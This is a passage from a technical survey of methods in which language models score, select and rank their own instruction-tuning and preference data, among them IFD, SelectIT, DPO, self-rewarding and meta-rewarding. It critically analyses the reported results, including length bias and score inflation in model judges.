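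In instruction backtranslation, the model being trained, rather than ChatGPT, grades the pairs. Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on 3,200 human-written examples and had it score 502,133 candidate pairs on a five-point scale. They trained the next model on the top-scoring pairs and the human examples, then had it score all the candidates again. After this second round, 41,821 pairs had the top score. Adding unfiltered pairs to the training data did not improve the model in any quantity, whereas adding more top-scoring pairs kept improving it.

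The final 65B model, Humpback, scored 83.7% on the original AlpacaEval, compared with 71.8% for Guanaco 65B, which was trained on 9,000 human examples from the same source. Humpback's judge was grading responses written by people, so it mainly had to detect instructions that did not fit and web pages that made poor answers. That is probably easier than finding a subtle error in fluent text from another model.

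### Grades weighted by confidence

A stated grade hides how sure the model was. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SelectIT*, use the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible grade from 1 to K. If S is the most probable grade and P′ are the probabilities, scaled to add up to 1, the adjusted grade is

$$S^{token} = S \times \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left|P'_i - P'_S\right|$$

The factor after S is 1 when the model is certain and 0 when all grades are equally likely. With K = 5, if the model gives 60% of its probability to a grade of 4, the adjusted grade is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. If it gives 92% to a grade of 3, the adjusted grade is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, so this pair ranks higher despite its lower original grade.

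SelectIT repeats this with five differently worded prompts and lowers the average when the results disagree:

$$S^{sent} = \frac{\text{mean}(S^{token})}{1 + \alpha \cdot \text{std}(S^{token})}$$

Here std is the standard deviation across prompts, and α is 0.2. Finally, it averages the results from Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B, weighting each model by its number of parameters. The 70B model therefore has 78% of the weight in the score used to select a 7B student's training data, although the paper describes the method as self-reflection without external models.

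The researchers applied SelectIT to Alpaca-GPT4, which pairs Alpaca's instructions with answers by GPT-4, and kept the top 20% of pairs. Scores are averages over six benchmarks, AlpacaEval and five that test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, languages and coding.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 34.1 | 44.7 |
| Random 20% | 34.1 | 45.1 |
| Pairs with ChatGPT's highest grades | 34.8 | 45.2 |
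| Longest 20% | 35.5 | 47.1 |
| SelectIT's 20% | 36.2 | 47.1 |

SelectIT gained about two points over training on the full dataset, but selecting pairs by length alone produced most of that gain, and all of it for the 13B model. The pairs SelectIT chose were longer than average and more often involved calculation.

### Signals from the student's own probabilities

Selection can also work without asking for a grade. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which measures how much an instruction helps a model to predict the response. The 2024 paper on Selective Reflection-Tuning defines it through perplexity:

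$$\text{IFD}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{ppl}(y \mid x)}{\text{ppl}(y)} = \exp\left(L_\theta(y \mid x) - L_\theta(y)\right)$$

The numerator is the perplexity of response y when the model sees instruction x first, and the denominator is the perplexity of y with no instruction. A value of 0.2 means the instruction cuts the perplexity to a fifth. A value near 1 means the instruction hardly helps, and a value above 1 means it makes the response harder to predict. The 2023 version instead divides one average loss by the other, which gives different numbers but the same threshold of 1.

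To compute the scores, the 2023 method first trains the model briefly on about 1,000 varied pairs from the dataset. It then discards every pair with an IFD above 1 and trains a fresh model on the highest-scoring pairs that remain. LLaMA 7B trained on the top 5% of Alpaca scored 34.7% on AlpacaEval, compared with 26.5% for the official Alpaca model. Human raters preferred it in 49 of 100 comparisons and preferred Alpaca in 26. With the top 10% of WizardLM, the result was closer, at 37 wins and 31 losses. MMLU scores fell by about five points in both cases, more than with AlpaGasus. In the SelectIT experiments, pairs chosen by IFD gave averages of 35.4 and 45.9, higher than pairs chosen by ChatGPT's grades and lower than pairs with the longest responses.

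IFD is itself sensitive to length. The loss L is an average per token, so if the instruction raises the total log-probability of a response by G, and the response has n tokens, then

$$\text{IFD} = \exp(-G/n)$$

An instruction that raises a response's total log-probability by 20 units gives an IFD of 0.37 if the response has 20 tokens and 0.90 if it has 200. Choosing high-IFD pairs therefore tends to favour long responses. After Reflection-Tuning, the average IFD of the Alpaca data rose from 0.71 to 0.84. The researchers interpret this as increased difficulty, but the responses had also become almost six times as long.

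Reversed IFD (r-IFD) applies the same ratio in the other direction:

$$\text{r-IFD}_\theta(x \mid y) = \frac{\text{ppl}(x \mid y')}{\text{ppl}(x)}$$

Here y′ is the response inside a prompt that asks the model to guess the instruction. A low r-IFD means the response makes the instruction easy to guess. Li and colleagues borrowed the idea from instruction backtranslation and treat a low value as a sign that the pair is feasible for the student to learn.

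### Selective Reflection-Tuning

The two measures decide which of ChatGPT's rewrites enter the training data. ChatGPT criticises and rewrites each pair as in the original Reflection-Tuning, and the selection then follows three rules:

1. Compare the original pair with the pair that has a new instruction and answer, and keep the one with the higher IFD.
2. Have ChatGPT rewrite the response of the winning pair, and keep whichever response has the lower r-IFD.
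3. Discard every pair whose response did not change in the second step.

All the scores come from the student, Llama 2 before any fine-tuning. Li and colleagues avoid a separate judge because its preferences might not match what this student needs. But every new student requires a new round of scoring.

The water example from the discussion of Reflection-Tuning shows how the rules work. The perplexities are invented.

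| Comparison | Text to predict | Perplexity alone | Perplexity given the rest of the pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | "100 degrees Celsius." | 40 | 8 | IFD 0.20 |
| New instruction and answer | "The air pressure is lower there, so water boils at about 90 °C." | 12 | 7.2 | IFD 0.60 |
| New instruction, short response | The question about boiling water on a mountain | 15 | 9 | r-IFD 0.60 |
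| New instruction, long response | The same question | 15 | 6 | r-IFD 0.40 |

The new pair wins the first comparison because 0.60 is higher than 0.20. The long response then wins because 0.40 is lower than 0.60. Since this response is a rewrite, the pair stays.

If the long response had drifted into advice about cooking pasta, the question might have been harder to guess, with a perplexity of 10.5 and an r-IFD of 0.70. The short response would then have scored better, and the third rule would have deleted the pair. The group uses this rule to keep the style of the responses consistent, but the rule also deletes pairs because their existing response scored better.

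In total, the process kept 46,325 of the 70,000 WizardLM pairs (66%) and 37,114 of the 52,002 Alpaca pairs (71%).

### Difficulty or mismatch?

A high IFD has at least two possible causes: the instruction may be so hard that the model cannot work out the answer from it, or the response may have little to do with the instruction. If someone paired "What is the capital of Tanzania?" with a bread recipe, the question would not help the model predict the recipe, and the IFD would be close to 1. A difficult mathematical proof could also have a high IFD, so the score alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

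The 2023 method deals with the problem by treating IFD values above 1 as mismatches. *Selective Reflection-Tuning* has no such cut-off, so a ChatGPT answer that doesn't fit its new instruction could win the first comparison because of its high IFD. The r-IFD step offers some protection, since the instruction is hard to guess from such an answer. But this step only compares two responses with each other, so it can still keep the better of two poor matches.

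*Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects training data for the hardware description language Verilog, discards every pair with an IFD of 1 or more and argues that 1 is a natural boundary because it needs no tuning. A partly mismatched pair with an IFD of 0.95 would still pass, and a method that favours high IFD would rank it near the top. As another safeguard, the researchers check that the code works before they calculate any IFD.

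That check matters because IFD does not measure correctness. An unexpected wrong answer has a high perplexity given the question, so it may score as more "difficult" than the right answer. If the model expects the wrong answer, as with "Dar es Salaam", it scores as easy.

On average, though, pairs with high IFD have been useful for training. In the 2023 experiments, the models trained on Alpaca's lowest-IFD pairs did worst, below those trained on random pairs. Extreme mismatches must be fairly rare in Alpaca, or the cut-off at 1 must remove enough of them. The experiments did not control for length, so differences in length may explain part of the result.

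Later papers still treat high IFD as a sign of difficulty. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) describes the selected pairs as hard but learnable, and prefers IFD to general quality scores because it measures difficulty for the model that will be trained. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) reports that rewriting instructions raised their average IFD from 0.642 to 0.682, and concludes that easier tasks cannot explain why its model improved. However, IFD would also rise if the new instructions said less about the answers. *T-SHIRT* (2025) calculates IFD over selected tokens instead of all of them, and shows a pair that scores high on ordinary IFD but low on the new measure.

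Selecting for low reversed IFD (r-IFD) removes short answers to simple questions, much as the rewriting prompts do. Li and colleagues give the example of an instruction to identify the type of the sentence "I drove to the store yesterday", with the response "Declarative sentence." The response is correct and complete, but its r-IFD is 0.921 because nobody could guess the instruction from it. A program that reverses a linked list scores 0.148, because the code makes the task obvious. The paper presents the short response as needing improvement.

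### How much the selection adds

On the original AlpacaEval, selection raised the 7B model's score from 78.9% to 83.5% with recycled WizardLM data and from 77.0% to 79.6% with recycled Alpaca data. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the improvement is fairly clear for WizardLM but uncertain for Alpaca. Average scores on the four benchmarks with known answers hardly changed, going from 56.2 to 56.8 for WizardLM and from 56.2 to 56.1 for Alpaca.

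The pairwise comparisons better isolate the effect of the selection rules. On 218 test instructions, GPT-4 compared the final WizardLM model with models trained on data from the same rewriting process but with a different selection of rewrites.

| How the rival's data was chosen | Final model wins | Ties | Final model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rewrites accepted | 68 | 97 | 53 |
| Rewrites accepted at random | 81 | 94 | 43 |
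| Similarity of instruction and response | 75 | 96 | 47 |
| Perplexity | 64 | 99 | 55 |
| IFD only | 58 | 107 | 53 |
| r-IFD only | 74 | 96 | 48 |

The final model won only 15 more comparisons than it lost against the model trained with all rewrites accepted. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. In another test, on 1,030 instructions, the final model had 329 wins, 434 ties and 267 losses. (These counts give a score of 1.060, not the 1.044 printed in the paper.) Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in eighty tries, so selection probably helps a little. Rewriting the responses had a much larger effect. The final model achieved its small lead with a third less training data.

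IFD seems to account for most of the benefit. The full method beat IFD alone by five comparisons out of 218, which could easily be due to chance. Using r-IFD alone appears to be worse than accepting every rewrite, although no test compared the two directly. Plain perplexity also came close to the full method, with 285 wins against 307 on the larger test set. The evidence that the two-measure rule works better than a simpler one is therefore weak.

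Human raters preferred the final model to the original WizardLM model, but this doesn't isolate the effect of selection either, because it combines the effects of rewriting and selection. Rewriting probably accounts for most of the preference.

Li and colleagues also used IFD to cut down the finished dataset, and compared the results with random subsets of the same size.

| Share of the 46,325 pairs | AlpacaEval, highest IFD | AlpacaEval, random |
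|---|---|---|
| 2% | 74.3 | 72.1 |
| 5% | 77.8 | 76.4 |
| 10% | 78.4 | 77.1 |
| 30% | 82.5 | 79.7 |

Subsets chosen by IFD beat random subsets at every size, by one to three points, and a model trained on only 926 pairs chosen by IFD beat LIMA, which was trained on hand-curated data. The random subsets were also strong, so the choice of pairs for training the student matters much less once ChatGPT has rewritten all the responses.

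### Comparing with other instructions

Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, argue that IFD makes the wrong comparison. A one-sentence summary of an article might also be a good response to "What is the main point?" or "Explain this to a friend". Such a pair teaches the model little about what makes a summary different from other tasks. Their score (TSS) therefore compares the actual instruction I with K plausible alternatives for the same input X:

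$$\text{TSS} = \log \frac{p_0}{(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_K)/K}$$

Here p₀ is the probability that the model assigns to the output Y under the actual instruction, and the other p terms are the probabilities of Y under four alternative instructions, which a larger model writes without seeing Y. If Y is four times as probable under the actual instruction as under the average alternative, the score is log 4, or 1.39. If the instruction makes no difference, the score is 0. A second version, TSS++, uses only the alternatives under which Y is most probable and adds a term that favours fluent outputs.

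Selecting by TSS favours pairs in which the instruction matters a lot, while selecting by IFD favours pairs in which it helps relatively little. It is odd that both are treated as signs of good data, since the two criteria are nearly opposite. They differ in that TSS holds the input constant, while IFD removes it along with the instruction.

The experiments used three models of about a billion parameters and three datasets, in all nine combinations. The main measure was the sum of four benchmark scores, which was usually between 130 and 160. With 5% of the data, the best method beat a random subset in eight of the nine combinations, but by an average of only 0.7 points. With 15%, the average gain was 1.25 points, and random selection was the best method in three combinations. Both averages overstate the benefit of selection, because Kadasi and colleagues chose the best of several methods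 after seeing the results.

The largest gain was for Llama on Alpaca. It scored 147.3 when trained on the 45% of pairs that TSS++ selected, 141.2 on a random 45%, and 139.4 on the whole dataset. In eight of the nine combinations, some smaller subset beat the full dataset. The discarded pairs were not necessarily bad, because when fine-tuning lowers a model's score, training on fewer pairs can look like an improvement. Qwen scored 154.2 with no fine-tuning, but 152.4 and 151.6 after training on the full versions of the other two datasets.

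### Conversations and coverage

Scoring pairs one at a time also ignores how they fit together. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (Li, Zhang and Ye, 2026) compares several methods by using each to select 10,000 conversations, then fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B on each selection. It ranks ten set-ups on twelve measures, including GPT-4o's ratings and overlap with reference answers, and averages the ranks (lower is better).

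| Selection method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 5.00 | 7.25 |
| All conversations | 5.67 | 7.25 |
| Random | 6.92 | 5.58 |
| IFD from a small model | 4.92 | 5.33 |
| Overall grade from Qwen3 32B | 6.00 | 4.67 |
| The paper's own method, MDS | 1.25 | 1.25 |

For Llama, only a few methods did better than not fine-tuning the model at all. For Qwen, IFD was barely ahead of random selection. MDS ranked first by a wide margin, but the underlying differences are modest. On one test set, GPT-4o gave the Llama models an average rating of 8.00 out of ten for random selection, 8.08 for IFD and 8.16 for MDS.

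MDS sorts the conversations into 1,000 groups by what the users asked, and chooses from every group while avoiding near-duplicates. It then uses Qwen3 8B to remove conversations whose answers have the wrong form, such as general advice when the user asked for steps. Among the rest, it prefers answers that stay on the subject and add something new. A filter based only on individual scores can keep thousands of similar conversations, or discard most of the examples on a subject, as AlpaGasus did with programming. But in the 2023 IFD experiments, models trained on a subset of Alpaca chosen only for variety did no better than models trained on random pairs.

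## Ranking a model's own responses to make preference data

Preference pairs let a model learn to avoid bad responses, which selection would discard. In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues had one model both write responses and judge them, and reported that it got better at both tasks over successive rounds of training. Later researchers have mostly tried to fix weaknesses in this method.

### Direct preference optimization

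Training on preferences used to take two stages: fitting a reward model, then using reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one stage is enough. Their method (DPO) starts from the same goal as the reinforcement learning stage:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\right]$$

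Here r is the reward for giving response y to instruction x, and π is the probability that a model assigns to that response. The model in training, π_θ, usually starts as a copy of a fixed reference model, π_ref. The KL term measures how far π_θ has moved from π_ref, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

The model that best meets this goal multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then divides by a factor Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

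$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

A response therefore has a high implied reward if training has made it more probable than it was in the reference model. To get from rewards to preferences, Rafailov and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that response y_w is better than y_l is σ(r_w − r_l), where σ is the logistic function. Z is the same for both responses and cancels out. This leaves a loss that contains only the probabilities of the two responses:

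$$L_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the implied chance that y_w is better is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the better response by 10 and lowers that of the worse one by 10. With β = 0.1, the expression in brackets is 2, the implied chance is 88%, and the loss is 0.13.

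Nothing in the loss checks whether the label is right. Training also changes the model most on pairs that its implied reward ranks in the opposite order from the label. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could make the model degenerate, but the weighting also means that a wrong label does extra damage when the model had the order right. They designed the method for human labels, whereas in self-evaluation the labels come from the model's own scores.

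### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written examples to get the starting model, M1. In each later round, the current model writes four responses to each new instruction and scores each response three times. They pair the responses with the highest and lowest average scores, discarding the instruction if all the scores are equal. They then train the current model on the pairs with DPO and use the resulting model in the next round.

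If the four responses have average scores of 4.3, 4.0, 3.7 and 2.7, the first and last form the pair and the middle two go unused. The first round of this kind produced 3,964 pairs and the model M2, and the second produced 6,942 pairs and M3.

The scoring prompt is additive, with one point for each of its five criteria. An earlier prompt, taken from instruction backtranslation, had the model choose one of five described levels of quality. With that prompt, the fine-tuned model agreed with human rankings on 26.6% of response pairs, compared with 65.1% for the additive version. Yuan and colleagues think the model could not easily break a multiple-choice question into smaller judgements.

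### Help from outside the loop

Several parts of the process did not come from the model itself:

- The 3,200 examples used for the initial fine-tuning came from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations, and people had given all of them the top rank.
- Another 1,630 examples taught the model to judge. A fine-tuned model wrote justifications and scores for responses that people had already ranked, and the researchers kept the ones that put the responses in the same order as people had.
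- The new instructions came from Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had trained with more than a million human annotations.
- Anthropic's Claude 2 helped decide when to stop training. Every 200 steps, it compared the model's answers to 253 validation prompts with the answers from the previous check.

The researchers also ran the loop without the 1,630 judging examples. The model often failed to follow the scoring format, and its valid scores converged on 4. As a result, few instructions produced a usable pair, and the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 pairs. These were evidently enough for much of the improvement, since the final model still beat the fine-tuned baseline in 50.4% of GPT-4's comparisons and lost 16.8%. With the judging examples, it won 62.5% and lost 9.8%.

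Later methods depend on people in similar ways. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that self-trained judges remove human preference labels from different parts of the process, but many still rely on supervised initial training, human-written prompts or human-designed scoring formats.

### Results of three rounds

The table shows how the model changed. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.0, without length control, against GPT-4 Turbo.

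| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length (probably in characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |

M3's win rate was higher than those of Claude 2 (17.2%) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.8%). But its answers were more than twice as long as M1's. Dubois and colleagues later showed that the raw win rate on this benchmark favors longer answers, so length may explain a good deal of M3's improvement. In a blind comparison on 50 instructions, the paper's authors preferred M3 to the fine-tuned baseline 66% of the time and the baseline to M3 18% of the time. This supports GPT-4's judgments, although the length of M3's answers may have influenced the authors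 too.

The win rate did not improve for questions about mathematics and logical reasoning, and accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has. They also point out that Open Assistant contains few reasoning tasks.

Most of the model's improvement at judging came before self-training. Before training on judging, the model agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. Training on 1,630 examples filtered by human rankings raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training added only three more points. Neither round trained the model on judging directly, so the researchers suggest that it judged better because it had become better at following instructions in general. The test used human-written responses, which may be easier or harder to rank than the model's own.

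Yuan and colleagues also tried using only the good responses, adding 11,254 with a perfect score to the supervised fine-tuning data. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%. Training on these responses may teach the model little because it already tends to write them, whereas a preference pair also shows what to avoid. In instruction backtranslation, adding top-scoring instruction-response pairs did help, but people had written those responses.

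### Judging the judgements

If the model's answers improve but its judging does not, its scores will eventually stop separating good answers from better ones. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares its own judgements.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. In each round, the model wrote seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every response 11 times. The researchers used the average scores to make preference pairs of responses, as before. To make preference pairs of judgements, they took the response whose 11 scores varied most. The model then compared its judgements of that response two at a time and decided which one followed the scoring rubric more accurately.

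Eleven judgements make 55 pairs, and the model, acting as meta-judge, compared each pair in both orders, so a single prompt could require 110 comparisons. Wins in the position that the meta-judge favoured counted for less. If the first judgement won 60% of the time, for example, a win in first place had a weight of 0.4 and a win in second place a weight of 0.6. The researchers converted the results into chess-style ratings and paired the highest-rated judgement with the lowest-rated one. They discarded the pair if the winning judgement was too long. They used DPO to train the model on pairs of responses and pairs of judgements in the first two rounds, and only on pairs of responses in the last two.

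### Length control

Wu and colleagues also changed how scores turn into pairs, to stop answers from getting longer each round. A parameter ρ defines a top tier and a bottom tier of scores:

$$\text{top tier: } S \ge (1-\rho)S_{max} + \rho S_{min} \qquad \text{bottom tier: } S \le (1-\rho)S_{min} + \rho S_{max}$$

The method chooses the shortest response in the top tier and rejects the longest response in the bottom tier. For example, if the scores for one prompt range from 3 to 5 and ρ is 0.4, the top tier starts at 4.2 (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3) and the bottom tier ends at 3.8 (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5).

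| Response | Score | Length | Role by score alone | Role with ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 2,400 | Chosen | |
| B | 4.5 | 1,500 | | Chosen |
| C | 4.0 | 1,200 | | |
| D | 3.6 | 2,100 | | Rejected |
| E | 3.0 | 900 | Rejected | |

When the pair is picked by score alone, the chosen response is almost three times as long as the rejected one, and DPO could easily teach the model that longer is better. With length control, the chosen response is shorter than the rejected one, but the contrast in quality is less clear. Here the gap in score falls from 2.0 to 0.9, and it could be as small as (1 − 2ρ)(S_max − S_min), which is 0.4.

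When the researchers turned off length control for the last round of ordinary self-rewarding, the raw win rate rose from 35.4% to 36.1% and the length-controlled win rate fell from 35.5% to 34.7%. Both changes are small, but they are what one would expect if the model were winning more often by writing longer responses.

### How much the meta-judge added

The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 show where the improvement came from.

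| Model | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9% |
| After fine-tuning on the judging examples | 25.5% |
| After four rounds of self-rewarding with length control | 35.5% |
| After four rounds that also used the meta-judge | 39.4% |

Self-rewarding with length control accounts for ten points of the total gain, and the meta-judge for four. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions, the model scored 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, each with a margin of error of about two points.

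The evidence that the model became a better judge is weak. On 170 pairs of responses, the final model agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the model trained without a meta-judge. With so few pairs, chance could produce a difference this large. When each model chose its own best and worst responses and GPT-4 checked the choice, agreement was 64.5% with the meta-judge and 64.4% without. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement did not last through the later rounds.

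The meta-judge also developed a bias towards higher scores. When two judgements gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Nearly every such pair then trained the judge to score higher, regardless of the response's quality. Its average score for a fixed set of responses rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good responses from excellent ones. The judge also began to give scores such as 4.75, despite instructions to use whole numbers.

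The meta-judge's preference for whichever judgement came first also grew, from 44% to 68%, despite the weighting. Wu and colleagues say this bias hindered further improvement in the third round. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists shared biases, cost and sensitivity to prompt wording among the approach's unsolved problems. When one model fills all three roles, there is no reason to expect the meta-judge to detect the judge's consistent errors.

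One way to avoid this problem is to use a better judge. *FairJudge* (2026) also trains a judge by DPO on pairs of judgements, but the preferred judgement comes from a stronger teacher model and the rejected one from the model in training. The teacher's judgement replaces the model's evaluation of itself, so this is again distillation.

### Keeping the two responses apart

Another weakness of self-rewarding, even with a good judge, is that the model's worst responses improve along with its best. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* with Llama 3.1 8B, using GPT-4o-mini to score the pairs. Over four rounds, the score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank to a ninth of its original size.

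DPO learns from the difference between the two responses, raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other. If the responses are nearly the same, the two changes mostly cancel out and the model learns almost nothing. The proposed remedy is to take the responses from different stages of training:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven responses, and the current model scores all of them. The current model's best response becomes the chosen one, and the worst response from either model becomes the rejected one.
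2. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
3. The future model writes seven more responses. If the current model scores one of them above the chosen response, it takes that response's place.
4. DPO trains the current model again on the improved pairs, and the temporary model is no longer needed.

Each round of the method trains two models, so the researchers compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. GPT-4o judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2.0.

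| Base model | Self-rewarding, raw | Temporal method, raw | Self-rewarding, length-controlled | Temporal method, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 3.4% | 8.2% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Llama 8B | 19.7% | 29.4% | 19.9% | 27.9% |
| Llama 70B | 32.9% | 33.7% | 35.6% | 38.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 18.1% | 35.9% | 21.5% | 34.0% |

The method helped the 7B and 8B models a lot and the 70B model much less. The 3B model's gain disappeared once the benchmark corrected for length. Most of the 8B model's benefit came from the old rejected responses. Without the future model, four rounds reached 29.1%, although the length-controlled rate was two points lower than with the full method. Old responses may help partly because a weak judge can more easily tell that they are worse, so fewer labels are wrong.

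The same experiments support Yuan and colleagues' finding about positive examples. Supervised fine-tuning on the 8B model's highest-rated responses reached at most 7.3%, compared with 19.7% for training on preference pairs.

### Two judges in one model

Researchers can use a model trained with DPO to rank responses in two ways. They can prompt it for a verdict, or they can calculate the reward implied by its probabilities. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that the two methods agreed on only about half of the pairs in a self-rewarding loop with Mistral 7B, about as often as they would by chance.

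Their method (SCIR) adds a loss term that pushes the two rankings towards each other. It applies DPO only to pairs on which the rankings agree, and it also penalises length in later rounds. The table compares it with ordinary self-rewarding, starting from Mistral 7B Instruct.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, raw win rate | 16.1% | 26.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |
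| Self-rewarding, length-controlled | 23.5% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 24.0% |
| Self-rewarding, answer length | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |
| SCIR, length-controlled | 22.1% | 28.8% | 34.8% | 35.0% |
| SCIR, answer length | 1,576 | 2,122 | 2,004 | 2,161 |

The raw win rate of ordinary self-rewarding rose every round, but its length-corrected win rate peaked after the first round and then lost most of the gain. A similar decline may have gone unnoticed in Yuan and colleagues' original results, which predate the length correction.

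Ordinary self-rewarding barely improved the weaker Mistral 7B base model, whose length-controlled rate was 10.7% both before and after three rounds. On a separate test of judging, this model's written verdicts were right only about half the time, so its preference labels carried hardly any information. SCIR raised the same base model's rate to 24.9%. SCIR's two rankings come from the same weights, so they can share errors, but on the judging test, the labels they agreed on were more accurate than those from either ranking alone.

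Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, compare the model with its own predecessor instead. The current model and the previous one each rank five responses by implied reward. Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, measures how well the rankings match. The researchers average τ over all prompts, convert it to a consistency rate C = (τ + 1)/2, and use every pair in both directions:

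$$L = C \cdot L_{DPO}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C) \cdot L_{DPO}(y_l, y_w)$$

Ordinary DPO always favors a wider gap in implied reward between the two responses, whereas this loss is lowest when the implied chance that y_w is better equals C. If C is 0.73, training stops widening the gap once it reaches log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Since C is a single number for the whole round, the method applies the same caution to obvious pairs as to doubtful ones.

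The researchers tested it on five benchmarks with known answers, using questions from the benchmarks' training sets as prompts. The scores are average accuracies after two rounds.

| | Before preference training | Self-rewarding | CREAM | Outside reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.4 | 40.1 | 50.5 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3 | 80.2 | 80.7 | 83.4 | 82.1 |

Ordinary self-rewarding made Llama 2 much worse. CREAM prevented this but raised the model's score by only about one point, far less than an outside reward model that could also use the correct answers. With the stronger Llama 3, CREAM matched or beat the outside reward model. The self-rewarding models in this comparison also used implied rewards, because written verdicts worked even worse at this size. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for another variant, in which the reward is just the log-probability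 of the response.

### Training the judge on pairs with a known order

A judge can also learn from pairs of responses whose ranking is known from how they were made. Self-Taught Evaluators, a 2024 method described in the survey of reasoning models, creates a good response and a worse one for each instruction. The judge then trains on its own written reasoning, but only where its verdict matches the known ranking.

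*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a continuing loop with three models. A Challenger writes difficult tasks, a Solver answers them, and a Judge scores the answers. Reinforcement learning trains the Challenger and the Solver, while the Judge trains on two kinds of preference pair. In one, the Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has been trained to answer tasks. In the other, the Challenger splits a task into parts, the Solver answers each part, and the combined answer ranks above the Solver's single attempt at the whole task.

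These rankings do not depend on the Judge's scores, but they can still be wrong. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. It agreed with the first kind of label 88% of the time at first and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder for both models. For the second kind, agreement was 21% in the first round, so most of those labels taught the Judge the wrong preference. Agreement passed 50% in the fourth round, once the Solver could answer the parts reliably, and later reached 70% to 80%.

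Starting from Qwen3 4B, the full method raised the average score on three open-ended benchmarks from 9.6 to 20.8, and the score was still improving after ten rounds. With a frozen Judge, the score levelled off after about three rounds and ended at 16.4. Updating the Judge clearly helped, but the method achieved about 60% of the gain without it. The Judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model trained on preference data, so the method relied on outside preferences even though the paper describes it as starting from zero data.

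Outside judges have mostly produced better results than self-judging in experiments, but not always. In the temporal experiments, a specialised 13B judge improved the results of both methods, while a 6B version did about as well as the model judging itself. Wu and colleagues found that a 34B reward model did worse than self-judging in the first round (24.6% against 27.9%), perhaps because it gave long answers higher scores. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, describes much the same recipe as Yuan and colleagues', except that the judge is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The judge scores four sampled responses to each prompt, and the model is then trained with DPO on pairs with a large difference in score.

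## Judging responses against written principles

When people rank responses, their standards are implicit in tens of thousands of labels, which nobody could read and summarise. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) instead wrote the standards down as short principles, which they called a constitution, and had a language model apply them to produce the labels. Reflection-Tuning's prompts also contain criteria, but those describe what improves almost any answer, such as more detail. A constitution can also cover what a model should refuse to do and how it should refuse.

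### Criticism and revision

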